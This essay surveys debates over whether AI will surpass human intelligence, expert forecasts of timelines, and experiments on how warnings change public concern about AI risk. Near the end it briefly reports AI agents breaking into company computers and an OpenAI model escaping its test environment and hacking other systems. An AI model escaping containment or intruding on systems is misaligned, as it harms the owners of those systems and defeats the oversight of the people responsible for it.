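Russell's collection of reasons for not worrying included Kevin Kelly's view that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly explains this view in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could. Kelly expects AI to be similar, far ahead of us in some ways and behind in others. He also argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do most things worse than a specialised one. After 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

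Squirrels are better than people at remembering acorns, but people decide whether to cut down the forest. Existential risk likewise depends on whether machines get ahead in the abilities that give control over events, such as science, strategy, persuasion and hacking. A machine that was better than every human at all of these would clearly be ahead of us, even if nobody could combine the abilities into one score. The abilities could also be spread across several machines. Kelly accepts that machines as a class outdo any human body, and a company could combine specialised AI systems in the same way.

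On the trade-offs, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the limits on human thinking come from biology and need not apply to machines. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can be as large as its owner can afford. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, which also finds Kelly's case unconvincing.

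Kelly wrote that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, but that he could find no evidence that its performance was. This was a fair challenge in 2017, but METR's time horizons are now one measure of performance that has grown exponentially. His objection to "thinkism", the idea that thought alone can solve such problems, has held up better. Curing cancer requires experiments on cells and patients, which take time. That limits how quickly a superintelligence could transform medicine, but does not rule one out. The objection also applies less to mathematics and software, where a machine can check its work without a laboratory.

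The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related argument in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She considers it a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, and she doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from common sense and from having a body. Her argument applies well to Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but less well to present systems, because a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

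### What machines might lack

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus think present methods won't produce machines that match humans, but they don't say that machines never can. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly to predict text has no adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan well. Marcus argues that neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, become unreliable when a problem differs from the examples they learned from. He wants to combine these networks with explicit symbols and rules.

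They could be right about this and the wait could still be short, because somebody might soon find what is missing. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought present methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. But 66% thought human-level AI already existed or would arrive within five years. If the same people answered both questions, at least

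52.4 + 66 − 100 = 18.4

percent believed both that it needs a breakthrough and that it is at most five years away. The poll is small, but it is a useful warning against treating "something is missing" as if it meant "not for a long time". The methods also keep changing. Companies now train language models partly by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct solutions, so criticism of systems that only predict text applies less than it did a few years ago.

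Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that human intelligence comes from the brain and body, a complex system that keeps changing in ways no such model can capture. They conclude that no computer can have human intelligence.

The weak point is the assumption that a machine must model the human mind to match its achievements. Kelly himself supplies a counterexample, since the inventors of aircraft used propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping ones. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines can't faithfully copy a person, a machine might still do better science than people do. They could reply that science, unlike chess, happens in an open world where past data don't prepare a machine for what comes next. This objection is serious,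 but people can check its predictions. Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines would not master human language, and three years later a language model passed the Turing test. Holding a short chat falls far short of mastery, but one would not expect a machine to get that far if mastery were impossible in principle.

Kelly has a milder version of this argument. He believes that only something like living tissue could think very much like a human, and that making such material would cost so much that having a baby would be easier. Bowden said almost the same in 1962. Neither rules out a machine that thinks differently from us and gets better results.

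### What AI could do by late November 2026

LeCun's and Marcus's doubts are about present systems, so recent results are the best test of them. When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can find its way around unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with extra software that manages the model's working memory using a method OpenAI designed.

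Both results need qualifying. Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test. On ARC-AGI-3, the right figure for Astra depends on whether the extra software counts as part of the system. The distinction wouldn't matter to somebody who just wants a job done, but the lower figure is a better measure of how well the model itself copes with new situations. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

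On 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his blog post *AI #195* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both since released newer models. A week later, he wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A blog post is weak evidence for such a large claim, although a proof in Lean is easier to check than most. If the proof is correct, it will be hard to argue that these systems only rearrange what people have already worked out.

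AI does worse at less well-defined work. Mowshowitz says in the same post that AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. That was in July, before Astra. In September, Help Net Security reported that humans still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

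AI systems seem to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. A doubter can reasonably say that most valuable work can't be checked this way, and that a system could prove any theorem and still be unable to run a company. But AI research consists largely of programming and measurable experiments. If AI takes over that work, it could help find what AI still lacks for other kinds of work.

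### What the experts forecast

Expert forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and concludes that all five have moved their predictions earlier in recent years and that none is especially reliable.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave some of the later dates in April and May 2026. It considered AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050.

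The earliest forecast dates come from people close to the AI companies. The AI Futures Project is a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. The term roughly means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

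| Forecasters | Date of survey or forecast | What AI would have to do | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 experts (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–13 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 1,580 AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than most professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
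| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI research, better than the best humans | 2027, without a slowdown |

The two dates from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. The gap was wider in 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large. Like the public, AI researchers seem to give very different answers depending on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

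The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel will *agree* that such AI exists, which probably makes its date later, since they might take years to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises another of the panel's questions. A comment on the post points out that researchers often ask people what others will say because it encourages honest answers.

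Critics also object to who gets surveyed. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed almost 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and about 10% replied. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects complaints about the 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined because some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Others objected to the survey's funding from effective altruists, many of whom consider AI an existential threat. Katja Grace,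 who leads the surveys, answered that opinions within her group are more varied than people think.

Dietterich's objection matters more for questions about consequences than for questions about dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey gives some idea of how much the choice of respondents affects dates. The median date was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on human-level AI, 65% of whom replied, and 2050 among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 29% of whom replied. That ten-year difference is small compared with the 56-year difference that came from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

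Doubt also varies with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself, but university researchers were more sceptical than AI company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see new systems first, but they have also chosen to work on something they believe in, for employers who profit from high expectations.

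### How much the short forecasts depend on

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, contains a model simple enough to check by hand. It predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated that AI was making programmers at these companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their normal speed. He thought the gain was doubling every five months and would have to reach 19, for a total speed of 20 times normal. That would take

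log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

until the spring of 2028. Anthropic's employees had put their own speed at 4 times normal in April, and starting from that figure gives September 2027. Kokotajlo's lowest plausible figure, 1.04 times normal, gives the spring of 2030.

The model's dates therefore depend heavily on the doubling time, but not much on how useful AI is today. If each doubling took 15 months, the three dates would range from late 2029 to 2037. Someone who expects progress to slow can accept the rest of the model and still put the event more than ten years away.

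The group's forecasts have also moved a great deal. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the same event from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, until the November update changed the forecast to a likely arrival in 2027.

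That update relied heavily on a new estimate from METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that AI performance on tasks with clear scores was improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Progress would then be

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast because of AI, which Lifland and colleagues say is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and it could not publish some of the data, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026).

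HeadTopics also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. Croxton (2026) raised the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the defence news site Defense One. Mowshowitz thinks these warnings are broadly right, but writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and that some people are overreacting.

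Human-level AI need not lead quickly to superintelligence, so someone could expect one and still doubt the other. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave a median 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of matching typical humans, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The 100 most-cited researchers gave lower medians of 5% and 50%.

### Within ten years, this century or never

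The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that AI meeting the panel's definition will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

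So a person who doubts that AI will surpass humans within ten years agrees with the typical expert on this panel, and isn't necessarily failing to imagine it. The doubt has become harder to defend since the panel answered, because Astra's results and METR's estimate came later, and the institute has found that its experts tend to expect too little progress. It is still reasonable for someone who thinks AI will remain unreliable wherever nobody can check the answer. But it is not reasonable to be *certain* that AI won't surpass humans within ten years, because even the panel's forecast leaves a substantial chance that it will.

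Doubting that AI will surpass humans this century means expecting the obstacles to remain despite another 74 years of research and any methods that replace the present ones. War or an enforced government ban could also prevent it, even if machines have no natural limit. Lifland and colleagues set these possibilities aside by assuming that nobody slows down.

The evidence is strongest against the belief that AI can never surpass humans. That belief is true only if every future method falls short, not just today's, and nobody has found a barrier that would guarantee this. Benchmarks cannot refute it, but machines keep doing things that its defenders expected to be out of reach. Few specialists now hold it. In the Cybernews poll, 3.9% of researchers said human-level AI was unachievable. The 41% who answered "never" in 2006 were asked whether machines could simulate *every* aspect of human intelligence,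 which some may have taken to include feelings.

Pollsters also tend to use the word "never". In October 2025, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the poll had offered "not for a long time", many might have chosen that instead, which is a much easier position to defend.

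## What changes people's minds?

If people are calm because they doubt that AI will surpass humans, evidence of what AI can do should worry them. Researchers could test this by showing results like Astra's to a random half of a large sample. They would then ask everyone, immediately and again a month later, whether they expect AI to surpass humans, how frightened they are and what they want the government to do. No published study seems to have done all of this. Myers and Everett came close with their British pilot study, in which people told that AI would surpass humans rated it as more dangerous. But they told participants the experts' conclusion instead of showing them the evidence.

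Other researchers have tested whether headlines, arguments, a public talk, forecasts, videos and hands-on use of AI change people's minds. Most measured how dangerous people thought AI was, or which policies they supported. Few measured whether people expected AI to surpass human intelligence, and hardly any measured fear.

### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about human extinction make people care less about harm that AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

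Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of introduction. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not tone.

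The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. The last column shows whether each result was still statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
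| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The warnings had a small effect. They changed answers by 0.28 on the five-point scale, which is 7% of the distance from bottom to top, and by 0.31 on the ten-point scale, or about 3%. Some of this effect may have come from reading anything bad about AI, since in February the same headlines also raised ratings for present harms, which they did not mention, by almost two-thirds as much.

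The "capability" ratings are only a rough measure of whether people believe AI will surpass human intelligence. The question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it, which Hoes and Gilardi later realised mixed several judgments together. Someone might also think AI could cause a catastrophe without being more intelligent than people, for example by helping a terrorist design a virus. None of the ratings in the table measures how worried anyone felt.

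Concern about present harms held up partly because people do not seem to see them as competing with existential risks. Their answers about the two formed separate clusters. Hoes and Gilardi conclude in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people take both seriously. Another explanation may be that five headlines are too few to displace worries that people have picked up from years of news. Rating scales also let people raise one concern without lowering another, which they could not do if they had to divide a fixed budget between them. The drop of 0.42 in May was the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

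In June people rated existential risks well below present harms for both capability and likelihood, but gave the two about the same rating for impact. The scale may have left too little room at the top for people to show that a catastrophe for humanity would matter more than biased software. Still, they seem to have been less concerned about existential risks because they found them unlikely, not because they thought the consequences would be mild. This gives the reviewer in The Argument some support, although people can find a catastrophe unlikely and still expect superintelligence.

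### Longer arguments

Reading an argument does not clearly change people's minds more than reading headlines does. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary of a test on about 570 people, arguments for AI risk raised people's estimates of the danger by an average of 1.3%. When people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons affected both their first estimates and how much they changed them.

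Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported a much more dramatic result from a pilot experiment. Participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who said "much more", and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Wilson asked people whether their concern had increased, and someone whose estimate had gone from 2% to 3% could truthfully say yes. People who have just read a warning can also guess which answer the researcher would like. Comparing answers from before and after the warning shows how much they changed, but people can still guess which answer is wanted.

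Field asked 111 AI experts to rate several statements before and after a short reading on AI risk. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly, but with so few experts and several different readings, Field could have detected only a large change. Most of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, a central idea in the study of AI risk, so the result can't be explained simply by their already knowing the arguments.

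### The Harvard book event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes discussing counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their answers.

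For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to hold the companies back. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time and 6 chose a lower one.

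| Had heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person, who had heard nothing before, raised their estimate. The fall among experts comes from just two people. Kestin and Soares suggest experts may have been better able to appreciate counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values well because they learn from human writing.

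Before the event, people gave similar estimates regardless of how much they knew. Afterwards, those who knew the least gave higher estimates than those who knew the most. This makes sense if the arguments were new to the newcomers but familiar to the others. It fits less well with the idea that people reject superintelligence because they dread it, since none of the newcomers lowered their estimate.

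Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.80, among those who had known only a little. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares interpret the greater confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But a good speaker can make an audience more certain whether or not the speaker is right.

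The audience was unusual. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 when they answered an almost identical question without the assumption about unhindered companies. That July, 70% of American voters agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in 2024 about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title may be easier to persuade than most. Their answers may also have had less room to rise, because many were already convinced. So we can't infer much from the six-point rise about how the same talk would affect a random group of Americans.

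Without a control group, we also can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. The event probably caused it, since hardly anything else could have changed people's minds in about an hour. But audience members might have given higher answers because the speaker had just finished and they felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares could have measured this by emailing the second survey to a random half of the audience a month later. Soares also has an obvious interest in the result, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

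Some people may have left because they were unimpressed. Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered it would have been

6.4 × 89 ÷ 129 ≈ 4.4 points.

The survey shows that informed discussion can raise people's estimates of the danger, but it did not measure fear. It also did not separate the chance that superintelligence arrives from the chance that it then does harm, so it does not show which of these estimates changed.

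### Showing people what AI can do

In their experiment on jobs, Menon and Zhang gave people forecasts meant to change their expectations. According to UC Merced, the forecasts did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when AI would automate their own job or other people's. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

This makes the experiment a weak test of whether disbelief keeps people calm. If a forecast doesn't change what people expect, their worry should stay the same whether or not it depends on their expectations. A fair test would first have to change those expectations.

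A demonstration might change people's minds more than a forecast would. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the core task they performed most often in their own occupation. The videos affected their support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. However, the videos showed a system that already exists, so workers who watched them may still doubt that a far more capable one will follow.

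Using AI does not seem to alarm people either. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain in July 2023, in which a randomly chosen group used generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and became more positive about the technology. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Because their policy views changed without them feeling more at risk, we can't use support for a policy as a measure of fear.

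The result seems to be some evidence against the claim that people would worry if they saw what AI could do, but a chatbot in 2023 made plenty of mistakes, and someone who tried it for a few minutes could have come away thinking less of its abilities. Trying it also gave people little information about what later systems will be able to do. No published trial seems to have shown people how quickly AI is improving, for instance with a chart of METR's time horizons, and then measured both their belief that AI will surpass human intelligence and their fear of it.

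In another experiment, reading expert commentary changed people's views on AI, but working for an algorithm did not. The political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 workers for online tasks and randomly assigned each a human or algorithmic manager. Some also read expert commentary on what AI might do to society. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that working for the algorithm affected people's job satisfaction and performance, but not their opinion weeks later of whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing and welfare.

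The commentary changed that opinion, and the change was still there days later. Workers who had been sceptical of AI in government became more supportive after reading about its accuracy and consistency, while reading about racial bias reduced support. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than any of the extinction experiments provide, though these opinions concern something much less frightening.

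In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people spend several days hearing from experts who disagree and discussing what they have heard. This format would avoid the Harvard event's self-selected audience and give people more information than five headlines. No assembly seems to have published figures on whether its members became more likely to expect superintelligence or more afraid of it.

### Extinction, jobs and children

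Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They want campaigns to start with jobs and children, then use the resulting public pressure to win rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. For example, a government concerned about harm to teenagers might require companies to test chatbots before release, and later use the same tests to look for more dangerous abilities.

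A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last.

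Forcing people to choose between messages prevents them from calling every one compelling, but it also means that some theme must come last, even if all six work. Someone could choose a message about children over one about extinction every time, even if the extinction message considerably increased their concern. To find out whether the extinction message works at all, Trippenbach and colleagues would need to compare people who read it with people who read nothing, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

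Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can also lower the whole theme's score. This happened with mental health, where one message described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero, meaning that people chose the other two as best and worst about equally often. A better message might likewise have raised the extinction theme's score, although the theme ranked last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it ranked fourth of six.

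The results also don't fit the explanation very well. If people respond to whatever is closest to their daily lives, messages about inequality and mental health should have worked better than messages about weapons of mass destruction, which hardly anyone has experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security helped the messages about weapons. If so, a message's effect may depend on whether people already worry about its subject, and messages about AI would work better if a campaign could link AI to an existing worry.

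Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which briefly increased after the CAIS statement in May 2023 but stayed low overall. The AI Safety Summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of young people who had used chatbots. This suggests that a story about a particular child draws more attention than a warning from experts. But search figures don't show whether anyone became more worried, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are volatile and a limited guide to lasting interest.

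The authors are not neutral. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which hopes to mobilise the public on AI, and the other two for the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. That makes their conclusion a little more credible, because they would presumably have been pleased to find that such warnings work on everyone. But the paper also recommends the kind of campaign that Seismic exists to run, aimed at two audiences that Seismic has identified. The authors acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

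Even if the advice is right, it does not depend on why people are calm. A parent could sign a petition about chatbots and children while thinking superintelligence is nonsense. Such campaigns might produce laws without changing anyone's mind about whether superintelligence will arrive or making anyone afraid of extinction.

Whether concrete messages make people act is also uncertain. In their own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and tested what they did as well as what they said. Some first read a fictional politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with people who read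 none.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

A single negative statement about jobs can increase support for intervention, which was already 64% among people who read no statement. People were more affected by a statement that opposed their existing view of the technology, whether that view was positive or negative. At Harvard, too, people who had heard the least of the case before changed their views the most.

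Political action was harder to produce. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced the share of people willing to sign a petition by about 3 percentage points, and Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less inclined to mobilise. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% of the sample did so when they got the link. Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages by what people *said* would make them act.

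### Whether events persuade better

People may need to see AI do something dangerous before they change their minds. Americans were probably more worried about extinction from AI in the autumn of 2026 than in early 2025. The break-ins by AI agents that summer may have raised their concern when years of warnings had not.

The autumn polls can't show this. Most asked new questions, and Quinnipiac's repeated question about harm in daily life found no increase over the summer. There is also no control group of Americans who lived through the same months without the incidents. The warnings from AI company employees, Amodei's essay and Trump's response all came at about the same time, so even a sudden rise in concern could have had several causes. The polls also asked mainly about danger, so a rise in concern would not tell us whether people had first become more convinced that AI would surpass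 them or had concluded that today's AI was already hard to control.

Besides, most people learned of these events from headlines. Someone who read that an AI had broken into a company's computers received a message, just like the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But this story was true, people heard it many times from different sources, and the companies responsible admitted it. Any of these differences could make it more persuasive than five rewritten headlines. Still, the growing gap in concern between liberals and conservatives suggests that people's reactions to the same news depend partly on their politics or on where they get it.

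A small study from that summer found less of a divide. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt. The firm reported that one sequence of messages worked with men and women on both sides. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes.

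That order largely follows the strategy Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, except that it eventually gets to catastrophe. However, Engagious was looking for a message in favour of safety rules, and people can support those without expecting superintelligence. The result also doesn't show how much the incident contributed, since it came in the middle of a longer story.

Pollsters could measure the effect of an incident by comparing people who answered a survey just before the news broke with people who answered the same survey just after. They would also need to ask the same people again some months later. If disbelief had been keeping people calm, those who became more convinced that AI would surpass humans should be the ones who became more afraid.
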